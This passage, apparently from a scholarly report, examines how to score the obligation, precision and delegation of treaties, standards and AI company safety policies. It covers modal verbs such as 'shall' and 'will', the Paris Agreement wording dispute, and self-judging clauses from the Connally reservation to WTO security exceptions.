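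Researchers can use these numbers to test whether precision and delegation are related. The designers of the dictionary measure found that going from the lowest to the highest level of delegation was associated with an increase of 20 percentage points in imprecise sentences, a large difference given that all 76 treaties scored between zero and 23.4 per cent. Pooling had no clear relationship with imprecision. The designers claim only a correlation, and when they counted vague words instead of vague sentences, the result for delegation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Koremenos and Hong report a similar pattern in the random sample, where less precise agreements were more likely to let an international body settle disputes. The two findings are more convincing together because they come from different texts and different ways of measuring precision.

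The pattern makes sense if drafters often leave the details to a secretariat or court, as they did in early European competition law. Abbott and colleagues called this combination common. The correlation doesn't refute the claim that the dimensions are independent, because drafters can still choose other combinations, but it does make adding the scores a bad idea.

Suppose two texts score the same on obligation, but the first scores 0.8 for precision and 0.2 for delegation, while the second scores 0.2 and 0.8. Their totals are identical, although the first is an exact rule that its author interprets alone and the second is a vague rule that a judge interprets.

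Adding the scores also changes how much each one counts if they are correlated. Variance measures how widely a set of scores is spread. If each scale has a variance of 1 and none is correlated with the others, the total has a variance of 3, and obligation accounts for a third of it. If precision and delegation instead have a correlation of −0.5, their sum has a variance of 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.5) = 1, so the total has a variance of 2, and obligation accounts for half. The ranking then depends more on obligation than the equal weights suggest, because the scores for precision and delegation partly cancel out.

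Latent trait analysis assumes that one underlying quantity makes every feature more likely, so if vague treaties tend to have stronger courts, the model could give precise wording a weight near zero or even a negative one. This problem may not arise in Lechner's data, because an agreement with a long environmental chapter is likely to name more topics and set up more committees. Researchers may therefore find that precision rises or falls with delegation depending partly on whether they measure precision by how many topics a text covers or by how few vague words it uses.

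Precision and obligation can also interact. Koremenos and Hong cite James Morrow's research on whether armies complied with agreements on prisoners of war. Clear rules affected compliance when at least one side had not ratified the relevant treaty, but had no detectable effect when both had. Adding the scores together can't capture this difference, because a sum counts an extra point of precision the same at every level of obligation. If the result holds more widely, precise wording matters most in texts that don't legally bind their authors.

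### Counting demanding clauses in human rights treaties

Researchers can also combine the scores by requiring several features in the same clause. Mulesky and Sandholtz (2019), in *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter?*, coded every provision of ten global human rights treaties. They called an obligation "demanding" if it was strong and precise and required the state to act domestically. Two coders coded each treaty separately, usually by paragraph or sub-paragraph, and the lead researcher settled their disagreements.

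Under this rule, a firm verb can't make up for vague content. If one clause of a treaty requires states to respect dignity and another encourages them to report every four years, a sum would count one strong clause and one precise clause, but Mulesky and Sandholtz would count no demanding obligations. The requirement of domestic action made little difference because 91 per cent of the obligations met it, so the measure depends almost entirely on strength and precision.

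Mulesky and Sandholtz found that adding 15 demanding obligations to a treaty lowered the likelihood of ratification by nearly 20 per cent, about as much as moving from a democracy to an autocracy. This is some evidence that the measure captures something governments care about. But the study covered only ten treaties, so it is hard to rule out that other differences between them explain the result, even with statistical controls. In *Reserving Rights*, Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) applied the same definition to reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. They expected states to attach more reservations to demanding provisions.

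A count of demanding obligations has an advantage over a percentage because padding doesn't lower it. But it favours long documents, since a treaty with 60 demanding obligations outscores one with 20 even if the 20 require more of governments. Like the DESTA index of trade agreements, it also doesn't account for what a state was already doing, so it doesn't fully measure depth.

### Which scores predict claims against states

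Ratings of investment treaties can be tested against what happened after governments signed them. These treaties protect foreign companies, and most let a company take the host state to arbitration. In IISD's *Reforming Investment Treaties*, Tarald Laudal Berge and Wolfgang Alschner describe five indices that Berge built from the United Nations' mapping of more than 2,500 treaties. The indices run from 0 to 1 and cover substantive obligations, flexibility, the range of investments and investors protected, precision, and the authority a treaty gives to arbitrators.

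An early version of the analysis linked two of the five, extensive obligations and broad definitions of who and what the treaty protects, to a substantially higher risk of claims. In Berge's final analysis of over two thousand agreements, substantive obligation was the only dimension of legalization that robustly predicted claims. More precise or more flexible wording did not significantly reduce the risk.

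This doesn't prove that obligation matters and the other two dimensions don't, because Berge's "obligation" differs from the concept from 2000. Abbott and colleagues' ladder is based mainly on legal status, on which these treaties would differ little, since practically all of them bind states in law. Berge's index rises with the amount of protection that a treaty promises to investors. That is closer to depth in DESTA's sense, but not in Downs and colleagues' sense, because the index includes no estimate of how the state would have treated investors anyway. Berge's flexibility index is the part of his data closest to the middle rungs of the old obligation ladder, since exceptions and escape clauses lower a treaty's place there.

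The result is also partly automatic, because each additional protection gives investors another ground for a claim even if the government behaves no worse. The study is therefore good evidence that the content of a promise affects a state's risk of being sued, but weak evidence about whether states keep stronger promises.

Flexibility may have had little effect because a clause that coders count as flexible can still fail to protect a government in arbitration. At least 100 investment treaties contain general exceptions for public policy, such as protecting the environment. In *Copper Mesa v. Ecuador*, arbitrators found that the government had withdrawn a mining licence arbitrarily and without due process. The treaty's exception didn't cover arbitrary measures, so it couldn't help Ecuador. Venezuela lost a series of cases over gold mines without invoking the exception in its treaty with Canada.

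Berge and Alschner add that tribunals have tested few of the newer treaties. The average treaty behind a claim was about six years old in the mid-1990s and is now close to 20, so most of the evidence comes from texts written before governments began adding precise definitions and exceptions. Newer treaties also vary more in delegation. According to UNCTAD (2025), the United Nations body that tracks these agreements, only 57 per cent of those concluded between 2020 and 2024 provide for arbitration between investors and states. As companies begin to rely on these texts, researchers will be better able to test whether precision and delegation affect the risk of claims.

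## What "shall", "should" and "will" show about obligation

Coders have had the most trouble with precision, because people disagree about how exact a sentence is. Obligation looks easier to measure, because most commitments contain a verb such as "must", "should" or "may". Software can find these verbs easily, and almost everyone agrees that "must" is stronger than "may". Linguists call these verbs deontic modals. "Shall" and "must" usually mark a duty, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission.

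But the same words have other uses. "The model may fail" describes a possibility, and "the test must have failed" states a conclusion drawn from evidence. "Will" is especially awkward because it can express a promise, as in "we will test the model", or a prediction about something the author may have no power over, as in "models will get cheaper". To avoid this ambiguity, people who write treaties and technical standards have agreed on fixed meanings for some of these verbs. But different professions have agreed on different meanings, which makes their texts harder to compare.

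### Fixed meanings in treaties and technical standards

In treaties, "shall" normally marks a legal duty. When governments want a document without legal force, their lawyers replace "shall" and much of the other treaty vocabulary. In the talk *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, Hill (2024), a consultant to the British foreign office, listed the usual substitutes: "participants" for "parties", "commitments" for "obligations", and "the participants will" for "the parties shall". The *Guidance Note* from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) also changes "shall" to "will". By this convention, even the word "commitment" suggests that a promise isn't legally binding.

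American lawyers are more cautious about "will". In *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs tells negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and to write "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. It also recommends avoiding "will", because the United States doesn't assume that a text using it is non-binding. A British and an American lawyer could therefore disagree about whether the same sentence is binding.

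In a submission to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, the United States explained that it reserves "shall" and "agree" for binding agreements because governments have few ways to show in a text that they mean to be bound. If governments also used these words in non-binding documents, readers could no longer rely on them to tell which documents are binding.

A manufacturer who wants to claim that a product meets a standard has to know which sentences are requirements. ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish technical standards, set out the permitted verbs in their joint drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021). "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. "Must" is only for constraints from outside the standard, such as a national law or a law of nature. A plain command, such as "Switch on the recorder", is also a requirement,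 even though it has no modal verb. ISO and IEC warn drafters against "may not", which could mean either that something is forbidden or that it is unnecessary.

For internet standards, by contrast, Bradner's (1997) *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, usually known as RFC 2119, gave "MUST" and "SHALL" the same meaning, an absolute requirement. The definitions caused some confusion because writers often, but not always, put the words in capitals. Leiba's (2017) *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, or RFC 8174, clarified that the special meanings apply only in capitals, and that a lower-case "must" has its ordinary English meaning.

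| Verb | Documents between governments | Internet standards, in capitals | ISO and IEC standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | Legal duty; avoided in non-binding texts | Absolute requirement | Requirement |
| must | Not on the British or US lists above | Absolute requirement | Constraint from outside the standard |
| will | Non-binding in British and Australian practice; unclear in US practice | Not defined | Not a permitted verb for a requirement |
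| should | Recommended by the US for non-binding texts | Do this unless there is a good reason not to | Recommendation |
| may | Often a right, in treaties | Optional | Permission |

"Should" is in the middle of every column, but its strength varies. Under the ISO and IEC rules, a company can ignore a recommendation and still claim to meet the standard. Under RFC 2119, engineers may depart from a "SHOULD" only if they have a valid reason and have understood and weighed the consequences. That "SHOULD" is closer to the "comply or explain" rules of company law than to advice, although RFC 2119 doesn't require anyone to publish an explanation.

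### One verb in the Paris Agreement

A well-known dispute over a modal verb took place on 12 December 2015, the last day of the Paris climate conference. The French hosts had circulated what they hoped was the final text. Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by adopting emission targets for their whole economies, while developing countries "should" continue increasing their efforts. Earlier drafts had used "should" for developed countries too, and American officials noticed the change. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, told the hosts that the United States could not support the agreement unless they changed "shall" back to "should".

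The hosts treated "shall" in Article 4.4 as a drafting error rather than reopen the text for negotiation, which might have encouraged other governments to demand their own changes. At the closing session, an official read out a list of technical corrections, which included replacing the word with "should". The conference adopted the agreement shortly afterwards.

The American objection was mainly about domestic law. The US constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and the Republicans who controlled the Senate in 2015 were very unlikely to approve this one. President Obama's lawyers believed he could join on his own authority, but their argument depended on the agreement not creating a legally binding emissions target. The word "shall" in Article 4.4 would arguably have created one. The final text used "should", and the United States joined in 2016 without a Senate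 vote.

The correction had a limited effect. The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty with either verb, and the American target, a cut of 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, stayed the same. Other paragraphs kept "shall" for each country's duties to prepare and communicate a climate plan and to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it. The United States was therefore legally required to do these things, but not to reach its target.

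If legal form is a yes-or-no matter, Article 4.4 is a recommendation inside a binding document. Abbott and colleagues would put it low on their scale of obligation, with other clauses that urge more than they require. Both descriptions are accurate, and both imply that a coder who gave the whole treaty a single obligation score would miss the distinction that the American delegation cared most about.

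Later interpretation can also give a treaty more force than its verbs suggest. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice unanimously found that parties to the Paris Agreement must "act with due diligence" in taking measures against climate change, according to ASIL, an American society of international lawyers. The court also treated it as a duty to make each new plan stronger than the last, although the agreement says only that the next plan "will represent a progression". The British convention that "will" creates no legal duty therefore doesn't automatically apply to a clause in a treaty.

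### "We will" in a memorandum and in a company policy

A diplomat who writes "the participants will share data" has usually chosen "will" because it is weaker than "shall". A company that writes "We will pause development if X" is probably not making that contrast, and its policy may not contain the word "shall". Most readers will take "we will" as a firm promise, as Stelling and colleagues did when they scored it above "we may consider" in their study of AI safety policies.

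Scoring both kinds of text on one scale can mislead. Suppose a researcher gives 3 points for "shall", 2 for "will", 1 for "should" and 0 for "may". A company's firmest promises, which use "will", then get the same 2 points as clauses that two governments worded specifically to avoid legal duties. If the researcher raises "will" to 3 to reflect the strength of the company's promises, those clauses score as high as a treaty's "shall".

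Governments often mean their non-binding promises seriously, so "will" is not necessarily weaker in diplomacy than in business. Hill quotes a memorandum between Britain and Rwanda that refers to the two governments' "commitments" to each other but states that the arrangement will not be binding in international law. The State Department likewise accepts in its guidance that a non-binding document can carry significant moral or political weight. In such texts, "will" indicates what kind of promise the governments are making, but little about how determined they are to keep it.

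The researcher therefore has to decide whether the points measure legal duty or how definite a promise is, because a scale that mixes the two will be wrong about one or the other. On a scale of legal duty, a company's "we will" may deserve no more points than the memorandum's, and readers who find it reassuring may be overrating it. Both may deserve a high score for definiteness. The simplest remedy is to record the document's legal status first, using evidence from the whole document, and to use the verbs only to compare clauses within it.

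The standards bodies object even more sharply to "will". IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, a style rule from a large association of engineers, allows "will" only in statements of fact, never for a requirement. An engineer who is used to this rule, and who may well have helped write the company's safety policy, could read "The safety team will review the results" as a description of what happens next.

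### The descriptive present

Companies often avoid modal verbs and write in the present tense: "We evaluate every model before release." This could describe what the company does now, set a rule for its staff or promise the public that the practice will continue. Suppose the company later stops evaluating every model. If the sentence was a promise, the company has broken it, but if it was a description, it was true when published and is now out of date.

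French statutes regularly use the plain present tense to impose duties, so a French lawyer might not read "the company evaluates every model" as a weak commitment. In English technical standards, though, the present tense usually just gives information.

Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, a study for the International Law Commission, describes a boundary dispute in which the Canadian provinces of Newfoundland and Nova Scotia disagreed about the status of a joint statement that used the word "be" on its own. The tribunal considered the tenor of the whole statement to decide whether "be" meant "should be", "will be", "shall be", "are to be" or simply "are".

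A rater can do much the same with a company policy. A present-tense sentence under the heading "Requirements" is probably a rule, while one in a paragraph about the company's history probably isn't. If the context doesn't help, the rater should record the sentence as ambiguous instead of giving it partial credit. A company could remove the doubt by adding "and we will not release a model that we have not evaluated".

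### Firm verbs with little force

The verb after "shall" often matters more than "shall" itself. Members of the International Monetary Fund "shall" only "endeavor" to adopt certain policies, so a member that tries and fails still complies. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which Abbott and colleagues also cite, requires states "to take steps" towards achieving those rights progressively. A state must act, but the covenant sets no deadline or minimum.

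Other clauses soften the duty with a condition. Under Article 7.9 of the Paris Agreement, each party "shall, as appropriate" engage in planning for the effects of climate change. A search for "shall" would count this as a duty equal to the duty to communicate a climate plan. But a government accused of breach could answer that it thought such planning inappropriate in its case. The position of the qualifier could matter too. If the clause read "Each party shall plan, using appropriate methods", a government could choose its methods but would still have to plan.

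A firm verb can also appear in a document whose authors had no power to make law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, includes the sentence "No one shall be held in slavery or servitude". That sentence has no conditions or exceptions, and its verb is stronger than the corrected one in Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement, but the declaration wasn't a treaty. Abbott and colleagues give the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment as another example, because governments approved it at a conference with no agreed law-making power.

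Arbitrators considered this problem in detail in the South China Sea case between the Philippines and China. In 2002, China and the countries of Southeast Asia had signed a declaration in which they "undertake" to resolve their disputes peacefully through "friendly consultations and negotiations". China argued that this obliged the Philippines to negotiate instead of going to arbitration. It had good precedent for its reading of "undertake", which the International Court of Justice had interpreted in the Genocide Convention as accepting an obligation.

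The tribunal was not persuaded. As Forteau recounts, it pointed out that everyone already agreed that the Genocide Convention was a treaty, whereas the status of the 2002 declaration was in dispute. Much of the declaration only "reaffirmed" existing duties or listed activities that the parties "may explore", and documents from the negotiations suggested that the governments had not meant to bind themselves. The tribunal found that the declaration was not legally binding, although it had a preamble and called its signatories "Parties", as a treaty would.

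American law is similar in principle. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an undertaking counts as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding, and the wording is evidence of that intention. A statement by all the parties that their text is or isn't binding may be better evidence. Forteau proposes that such a statement should be enough to establish their intention, though he considers adding "generally" to allow for exceptions. A rater should therefore look for one before counting verbs.

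### Weak verbs with unexpected force

"May" often leaves its subject free to choose, but it can limit someone else. Abbott and colleagues note that treaties usually use "may" to express rights. If a treaty provides that "each party may inspect the other's laboratories", each government has to let the inspectors in. RFC 2119 is explicit that a software developer who leaves out an optional feature must still make sure that the software works with products that include it.

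In a company policy, the effect of "may" depends largely on its subject. "We may share our test results with the government" usually adds nothing, because the company could have shared them anyway. But "Any employee may report a breach directly to the board" would restrict the company's managers, who could no longer punish an employee for bypassing them. A scale that gives "may" the lowest score would rate both sentences the same.

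"Should" can also have consequences drafters didn't intend. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing about German workplace safety, warn committees not to fill technical standards with material they don't mean as requirements. If an accident leads to a claim, a judge may decide that the manufacturer knew of this material and should have followed it.

### Scoring obligation by verb

Researchers use verbs in several coding schemes, and a 2026 codebook for AI safety policies ranks commitments from "must" down to "may". Researchers could test such a ranking by comparing it with the judgments of people who had read the same sentences in full. Lechner compared software with human coders, but her search patterns covered courts, committees and many other features as well as duties, so her results are only a partial guide and can't show how well verbs alone would do.

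Five invented sentences from a company policy show where a scorer based only on verbs would probably go wrong.

| Sentence | Score by verb | How the company could break it |
|---|---|---|
| "Models will become more capable." | High | It can't, because this is a prediction |
| "We will consider pausing where appropriate." | High | By never considering a pause when one would be appropriate |
| "We should finish testing before release." | Middle | Unclear without a definition of "should" |
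| "Any employee may report a breach directly to the board." | Low | By stopping or punishing an employee who does |
| "No model leaves testing without the safety officer's signature." | None | By releasing a model without one, if the sentence is a rule |

The scorer ranks the first two sentences highest and the last two lowest. Someone who ranked them by asking how the company could break each one would nearly reverse that order. Sentences like the last one are not rare. Leiba points out that "a lot of normative text" in internet standards sets requirements without using any of the defined words.

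More careful software could avoid some of these errors. It could ignore sentences whose subject isn't the company or its staff, and give "will" a lower score when "consider", "aim" or "endeavour" follows it. It could also flag words such as "appropriate", which the dictionary measure of imprecision already counts. But a person, or a program that understands context, would still need to decide whether the last example is a rule.

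Drafters could define their verbs, as internet standards do. A safety policy might begin by saying that "must" marks a step no manager can waive, and "should" marks one a manager can skip only by recording a reason. Staff would know what to do, and outsiders could distinguish a deliberate "should" from a careless one. The definitions wouldn't make the policy legally binding. RFC 2119, which defines these verbs for internet standards, notes that their force depends on the requirement level of the document in which they appear, so a "MUST" in an optional standard applies only to those who choose to follow it.

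Verbs are most useful for comparing two versions of one clause by the same author. When Google DeepMind changed "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary", the subject stayed the same and the drafters had the old wording in front of them. The new clause is easier to comply with, however strictly one reads "will". The words "if deemed necessary" weaken it as much as "may" does, because they let the company decide whether an update is necessary. Comparing two companies is riskier, because one may write "must" where the other writes "we will" or "we evaluate" and mean the same thing. A rater could still use verbs to find the clauses worth reading, as long as the search also includes present-tense rules and plain commands.

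## Clauses that let a party judge its own obligations

Governments have put phrases similar to Google DeepMind's "if deemed necessary" in treaties since at least 1890. Lawyers still disagree about whether a duty is binding when the party that owes it decides whether it applies.

### Auto-interpretation and self-judging clauses

Most treaties have no court, so each government must work out for itself what it has promised. The international lawyer Leo Gross called this auto-interpretation in the 1953 chapter *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*. He argued that a state may interpret the law for itself when nobody else has authority to do so, but that its interpretation is not a decision and does not bind other states.

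Suppose a country promises to keep heavy lorries off a border bridge, then sends a 30-tonne lorry across and says that 30 tonnes isn't heavy. Its neighbour can disagree. Neither view prevails until the two governments agree or ask someone else to decide, and in the meantime the neighbour can keep claiming a breach.

A self-judging clause lets a party's own opinion determine whether its promise applies. If the promise covers only "lorries that the sending state considers heavy", the neighbouring state can't prove a breach by weighing a lorry. It can argue only that the sending state doesn't really hold the opinion it has expressed.

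Some treaties contain both objective and self-judging conditions. Schill (2011), in *Self Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement*, describes two grounds on which France and Djibouti may refuse to help with each other's criminal investigations. A state may refuse if the offence isn't punishable in both countries, which anyone can check by reading the two criminal codes. It may also refuse if it "considers" that helping would be likely to harm its security or other essential interests.

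The difference decided part of *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The United States relied on an exception in a 1956 treaty between the two countries, which allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) compared this exception with Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers action that a state "considers necessary". Because the 1956 treaty did not include "considers", the Court judged necessity for itself and rejected the American defence. Arbitrators later used the same reasoning against Argentina, which claimed that it alone could judge the measures it took in its financial crisis of 2001 and 2002. The United States responded to the Nicaragua ruling by making "it considers" a standard part of its investment treaties.

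### The Connally reservation and the Norwegian loans

In 1946 the United States agreed that other countries could sue it at the International Court of Justice if they had accepted the Court's jurisdiction too. But it excluded disputes about matters essentially within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". These words became known as the Connally reservation, after the senator who proposed them. Ten other states, including France, made similar reservations.

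A defendant could rely on the claimant's reservation as well as its own. For example, France sued Norway on behalf of French investors who held Norwegian bonds and wanted payment in gold. Norway had no such reservation, but it invoked the French one and declared the matter domestic. In 1957 the Court accepted Norway's argument and declined to hear the case. It did not examine whether the reservation was valid, because neither government had questioned that.

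The British judge Hersch Lauterpacht agreed that the Court couldn't hear the case, but he argued in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1957) that this was because France had never validly accepted its jurisdiction. Part of his argument was that the Court's statute gives the Court, not the parties, the power to settle disputes about its jurisdiction. The other part, which applies to promises in general, was that France had accepted an obligation only as far as France thought it had, and this "means that it has undertaken no obligation". He regarded the French text as a statement of political purpose, not a legal instrument.

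Lauterpacht held that treaties without courts are still binding, because they settle what each party must do and neither party has to accept the other's interpretation. This is close to Gross's distinction. A state that interprets a treaty for itself can be wrong about its duty, whereas the French reservation made France's own view legally decisive.

Another objection was that the reservation covered only domestic matters and left the rest of France's acceptance intact. Lauterpacht thought almost any dispute could plausibly count as domestic, because governments mostly act on their own territory and under their own laws. This reply depends on how broad the exception is. If France had reserved the right to decide only which disputes concerned fishing, most of its acceptance would have survived.

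### Whether good faith limits the decision

Norway itself had taken a milder view of the reservation. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant* notes that Norway accepted that a government had to interpret such a reservation in good faith, and added that the Court could still act if a government used the reservation in a case that plainly wasn't domestic.

Lauterpacht had held much the same view in 1953 but changed his mind. He still thought states had a duty to use their reservations honestly. But he thought this duty had legal meaning only if someone impartial could check whether a state had complied, and the governments that wrote these reservations had refused to let the Court do so.

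The United States sued Bulgaria over an airliner shot down in 1955, and Bulgaria invoked the American reservation. The United States first argued that nobody could use the reservation arbitrarily. In 1960 it withdrew both the argument and the case, and told the Court that a determination under the reservation was final even if it was arbitrary. It had presumably realised that the limit it wanted to impose on Bulgaria would one day apply to itself.

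The ICJ finally ruled on such a clause in *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008). Bernard Borrel, a French official working in Djibouti's justice ministry, had died in the country in 1995, and Djibouti asked France for its file on the death. A French investigating judge refused, relying on the clause that Schill quotes. The Court held that the clause gave France "a very considerable discretion", but that France had to exercise it in good faith.

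The Court then checked whether the right person had made the decision and whether the reasons were of a kind that the clause allowed. It accepted a French court's ruling that the right person was the investigating judge. She had written that the file contained intelligence documents and that releasing them would compromise France's fundamental interests, and the Court found these reasons sufficient. It noticed that she hadn't shown why France couldn't send the file without the secret pages, but did not treat this as evidence of bad faith.

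France did lose on a related point, because another article of the convention required reasons for any refusal and the French ambassador had written only that France was "not in a position to comply". The Court added that citing the self-judging clause alone would not have been enough either. A brief explanation allows the refusing state to show its good faith and may help the other state revise its request so that it succeeds. But France kept its right to refuse, and Djibouti's only remedy was the Court's statement that France had broken the duty to give reasons.

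### Russia's transit restrictions

In 2019, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel gave the first ruling on Article XXI, the GATT clause that the ICJ had mentioned in 1986. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia. Article XXI lets a state take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in listed circumstances, including "time of war or other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that it alone could judge every part of this and that the panel should only record that Russia had invoked the article.

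According to WTO (2019), a panel can decide, as questions of fact, whether an emergency exists and whether the state acted during it. A political or economic quarrel isn't enough by itself to count as an emergency. The article's words "which it considers" apply to whether the action is necessary, so the state judges that itself.

The state also has some freedom to define its essential security interests, as long as it does so in good faith. A blog post, *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), quotes the panel's requirement that the measures be "not implausible" as a way of protecting those interests. Russia met this requirement and won the case.

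The panel found support in the records of 1947, when the American delegation that drafted the clause was divided over how much to leave to each government. One delegate said that "it would be far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to let countries escape it under the pretext of national security. A Dutch delegate worried that, because some peace treaties were still unsigned, his government could call the post-war period an emergency and use this to protect its farmers. The Americans voted to let each state judge whether a measure was necessary, but not whether one of the listed circumstances existed. By 2019 the United States had reversed its position and supported Russia's view that no panel could judge the matter.

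Later cases showed that governments could lose. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, and that denying a Qatari broadcaster access to Saudi lawyers could plausibly serve Saudi security. But it saw no plausible connection between security and the failure to prosecute a business that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes. In 2022 panels rejected the United States' defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs as necessary for its security. They found no emergency in international relations, which is a condition of the article that a state can't judge for itself. Both governments appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had stopped functioning in 2019, so neither loss became binding.

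Some governments have responded with stronger wording. Under a 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru, if a party invokes the security exception, arbitrators "shall find that the exception applies". Since 2018, India's new investment treaties have barred tribunals from reviewing a party's decision to invoke such an exception.

| Wording of the exception | Who judges necessity | What a tribunal can review |
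|---|---|---|
| "necessary" | The tribunal | The whole defence |
| "which it considers necessary" | The state | Good faith, and any conditions outside those words |
| The tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" | The state | Perhaps only whether the state has invoked the exception |

The rulings since 2008 don't show that Lauterpacht was wrong. In those cases a court or panel already had authority over the rest of the treaty, whereas the French reservation concerned whether the Court could hear a case at all. The states in the later cases also had not clearly excluded review of good faith. On his reasoning, the newest American and Indian clauses would leave little legal duty wherever they apply. The later rulings are better evidence that the words "it considers" don't have this effect by themselves.

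These cases also show how little a good-faith review covers. A reviewer can check who decided, what reasons they gave and whether those reasons make sense, but not whether the measure was necessary. The steel tariffs failed because the article also contained a condition that the panels could check for themselves. Without such a condition, the reviewer can examine only the party's honesty, and a careful party can usually produce a plausible reason.

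### Illusory promises

Contract lawyers faced the same problem long before the ICJ existed. Lauterpacht cited a rule in the French civil code that an obligation is void if it depends on a "potestative condition", one that the person making the promise controls. The WTO panel used the same term when it refused to let a state's duties depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will" of that state.

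American lawyers call a statement like "I will sell you my car for $5,000 if I decide to" an illusory promise. The seller can keep the car without breaking any commitment, so a buyer who sued would lose.

Courts often enforce promises that depend on one side's judgment. In the Californian case *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre, provided that the developer could first arrange "satisfactory" leases with tenants. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had never been bound. The court disagreed, because the developer had to judge the leases honestly. A developer who found cheaper land elsewhere and then pretended to dislike the leases would have broken the contract.

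"If I want to" is a weaker commitment than "if I am satisfied with the leases". The second condition refers to something other than the speaker's wishes, and a court can look for signs that the speaker is lying about it. "If we determine that the model is dangerous" is closer to the second. It still commits the company to something, because the company could break it by deciding that the model is dangerous and carrying on anyway. In a contract case, though, the other side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which people who read a company's safety policy usually can't do.

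### A company that judges its own lead

Anthropic's promise to delay development "as needed" is a current example, because it lapses once the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If the promise depended on the lead itself, an outsider could compare published test results and argue that Anthropic was still ahead and still had to wait. Because it depends on Anthropic's belief, the outsider would have to show that the company still believed it had a significant lead.

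If Anthropic ended a delay, saying it had lost its lead, but told investors the same week that its rivals were a year behind, few people would find its explanation plausible. But the evidence will usually be mixed. A company may be ahead in writing software and behind in biology, and could honestly conclude either that it leads or that it doesn't, much as a government could call almost any dispute domestic.

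More exact drafting doesn't necessarily solve this. A hypothetical AI policy might say, "If we determine that a model can break into a bank's network without human help, we will stop training it within 24 hours and will not resume for 90 days." The verbs are firm, the danger is specific, the deadlines are exact, and a coder would find no vague words such as "appropriate". But the company has to stop only if it makes this determination, and the clause doesn't require it to make one. If it never tested the model for this ability, it could keep training without breaking its promise.

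It would help if the company promised to run a named test by a certain date, so that it couldn't avoid the question, and to publish its conclusion and reasons. Publication would let outsiders ask what the ICJ asked of France. They still couldn't overrule the company, but it would have to defend a particular explanation.

A company may also rule against its own interests. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. But such a decision is evidence about how the company uses its discretion, and the wording would also have allowed the opposite.

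### Which score to lower

A rater has to decide whether such a clause is weak on obligation, delegation or both. Comparing three invented conditions for a pause helps separate the two.

| Condition for a pause | Effect on obligation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| "If a model scores above 60 per cent on test T" | None | None |
| "If we determine that a model is dangerous" | Lowers it | None |
| "If an outside panel determines that a model is dangerous" | None | High, if the panel's decision binds the company |

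The first two conditions differ in strength, but a rater who looked for the difference only under delegation would miss it, because neither condition gives an outsider any authority. Under the first, the company may interpret its own test results, but anyone who sees them can contradict its interpretation. The second depends only on the company's opinion.

The deduction therefore belongs under obligation. Abbott and colleagues also treat escape clauses as a matter of obligation, and they note that the withdrawal clause in arms control treaties softens the duty more because it is self-judging. But they add that its drafters meant it to restrain states that might otherwise have claimed an unconditional right to leave. The size of the deduction should depend on what the author could have done without the clause. For example, "we may withdraw if we determine that our survival is at stake" is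 a stronger commitment than "we may withdraw at any time".

The delegation rating should also fall if the clause takes a decision away from an outsider who would otherwise have made it. Under the GATT, such a clause lets a panel judge only whether a state's claim that a measure was necessary is plausible, not whether the measure was necessary. Most company policies have no such outsider, so their delegation rating should not change. The precision rating should stay the same in every case, because a promise to stop within 24 hours is equally exact whoever decides when the 24 hours begin.

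A rater can judge the size of the deduction by crossing out the self-judging words and seeing how much the obligation changes. Without "we determine that", the clause about the bank's network would apply as soon as a model had the ability, whether or not the company had looked for it. The deduction should be large because that obligation is much more demanding. If a policy says "We will publish the results within 30 days, in whatever format we consider clearest", crossing out "we consider" changes almost nothing, so the rater can ignore those words.

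## How corporate codes and private standards have been rated

Companies, trade associations and campaign groups also write rules for conduct across borders, which lawyers call private transnational regulation. These rules aren't part of any treaty, so scales designed for law between states may not fit them. The first two large attempts to rate company codes appeared in 1999, a year before "The Concept of Legalization". Their designers chose what to measure without obligation, precision and delegation in mind, so their schemes are a useful check on what those three dimensions cover.

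Governments had tried to write the rules first. In the late 1970s the International Labour Organization drew up a code for multinational companies, but its members couldn't agree on sanctions and the code stayed voluntary. *Setting new global rules?* (Kolk and van Tulder, 2005) recounts that one company adopted it. Trade unions then used the code against that company's managers in an industrial dispute, and no other company dared to adopt it. Managers evidently thought that even a voluntary text could be used against them once other people could quote it. When companies returned to codes in the 1990s, many wrote their own.

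### Specificity and compliance

Kolk and van Tulder published their rating scheme with Carlijn Welters in 1999. It estimates "compliance likelihood", the probability that companies will follow a code. They applied it to 132 codes: 84 from large companies, 24 from business associations, 13 from campaign groups, unions and churches, and 11 from international organisations. Nine items measured how specific a code was and five measured its provisions for compliance. A later version added a sixth compliance item. The last column below is an interpretation, since the scheme doesn't use the three dimensions.

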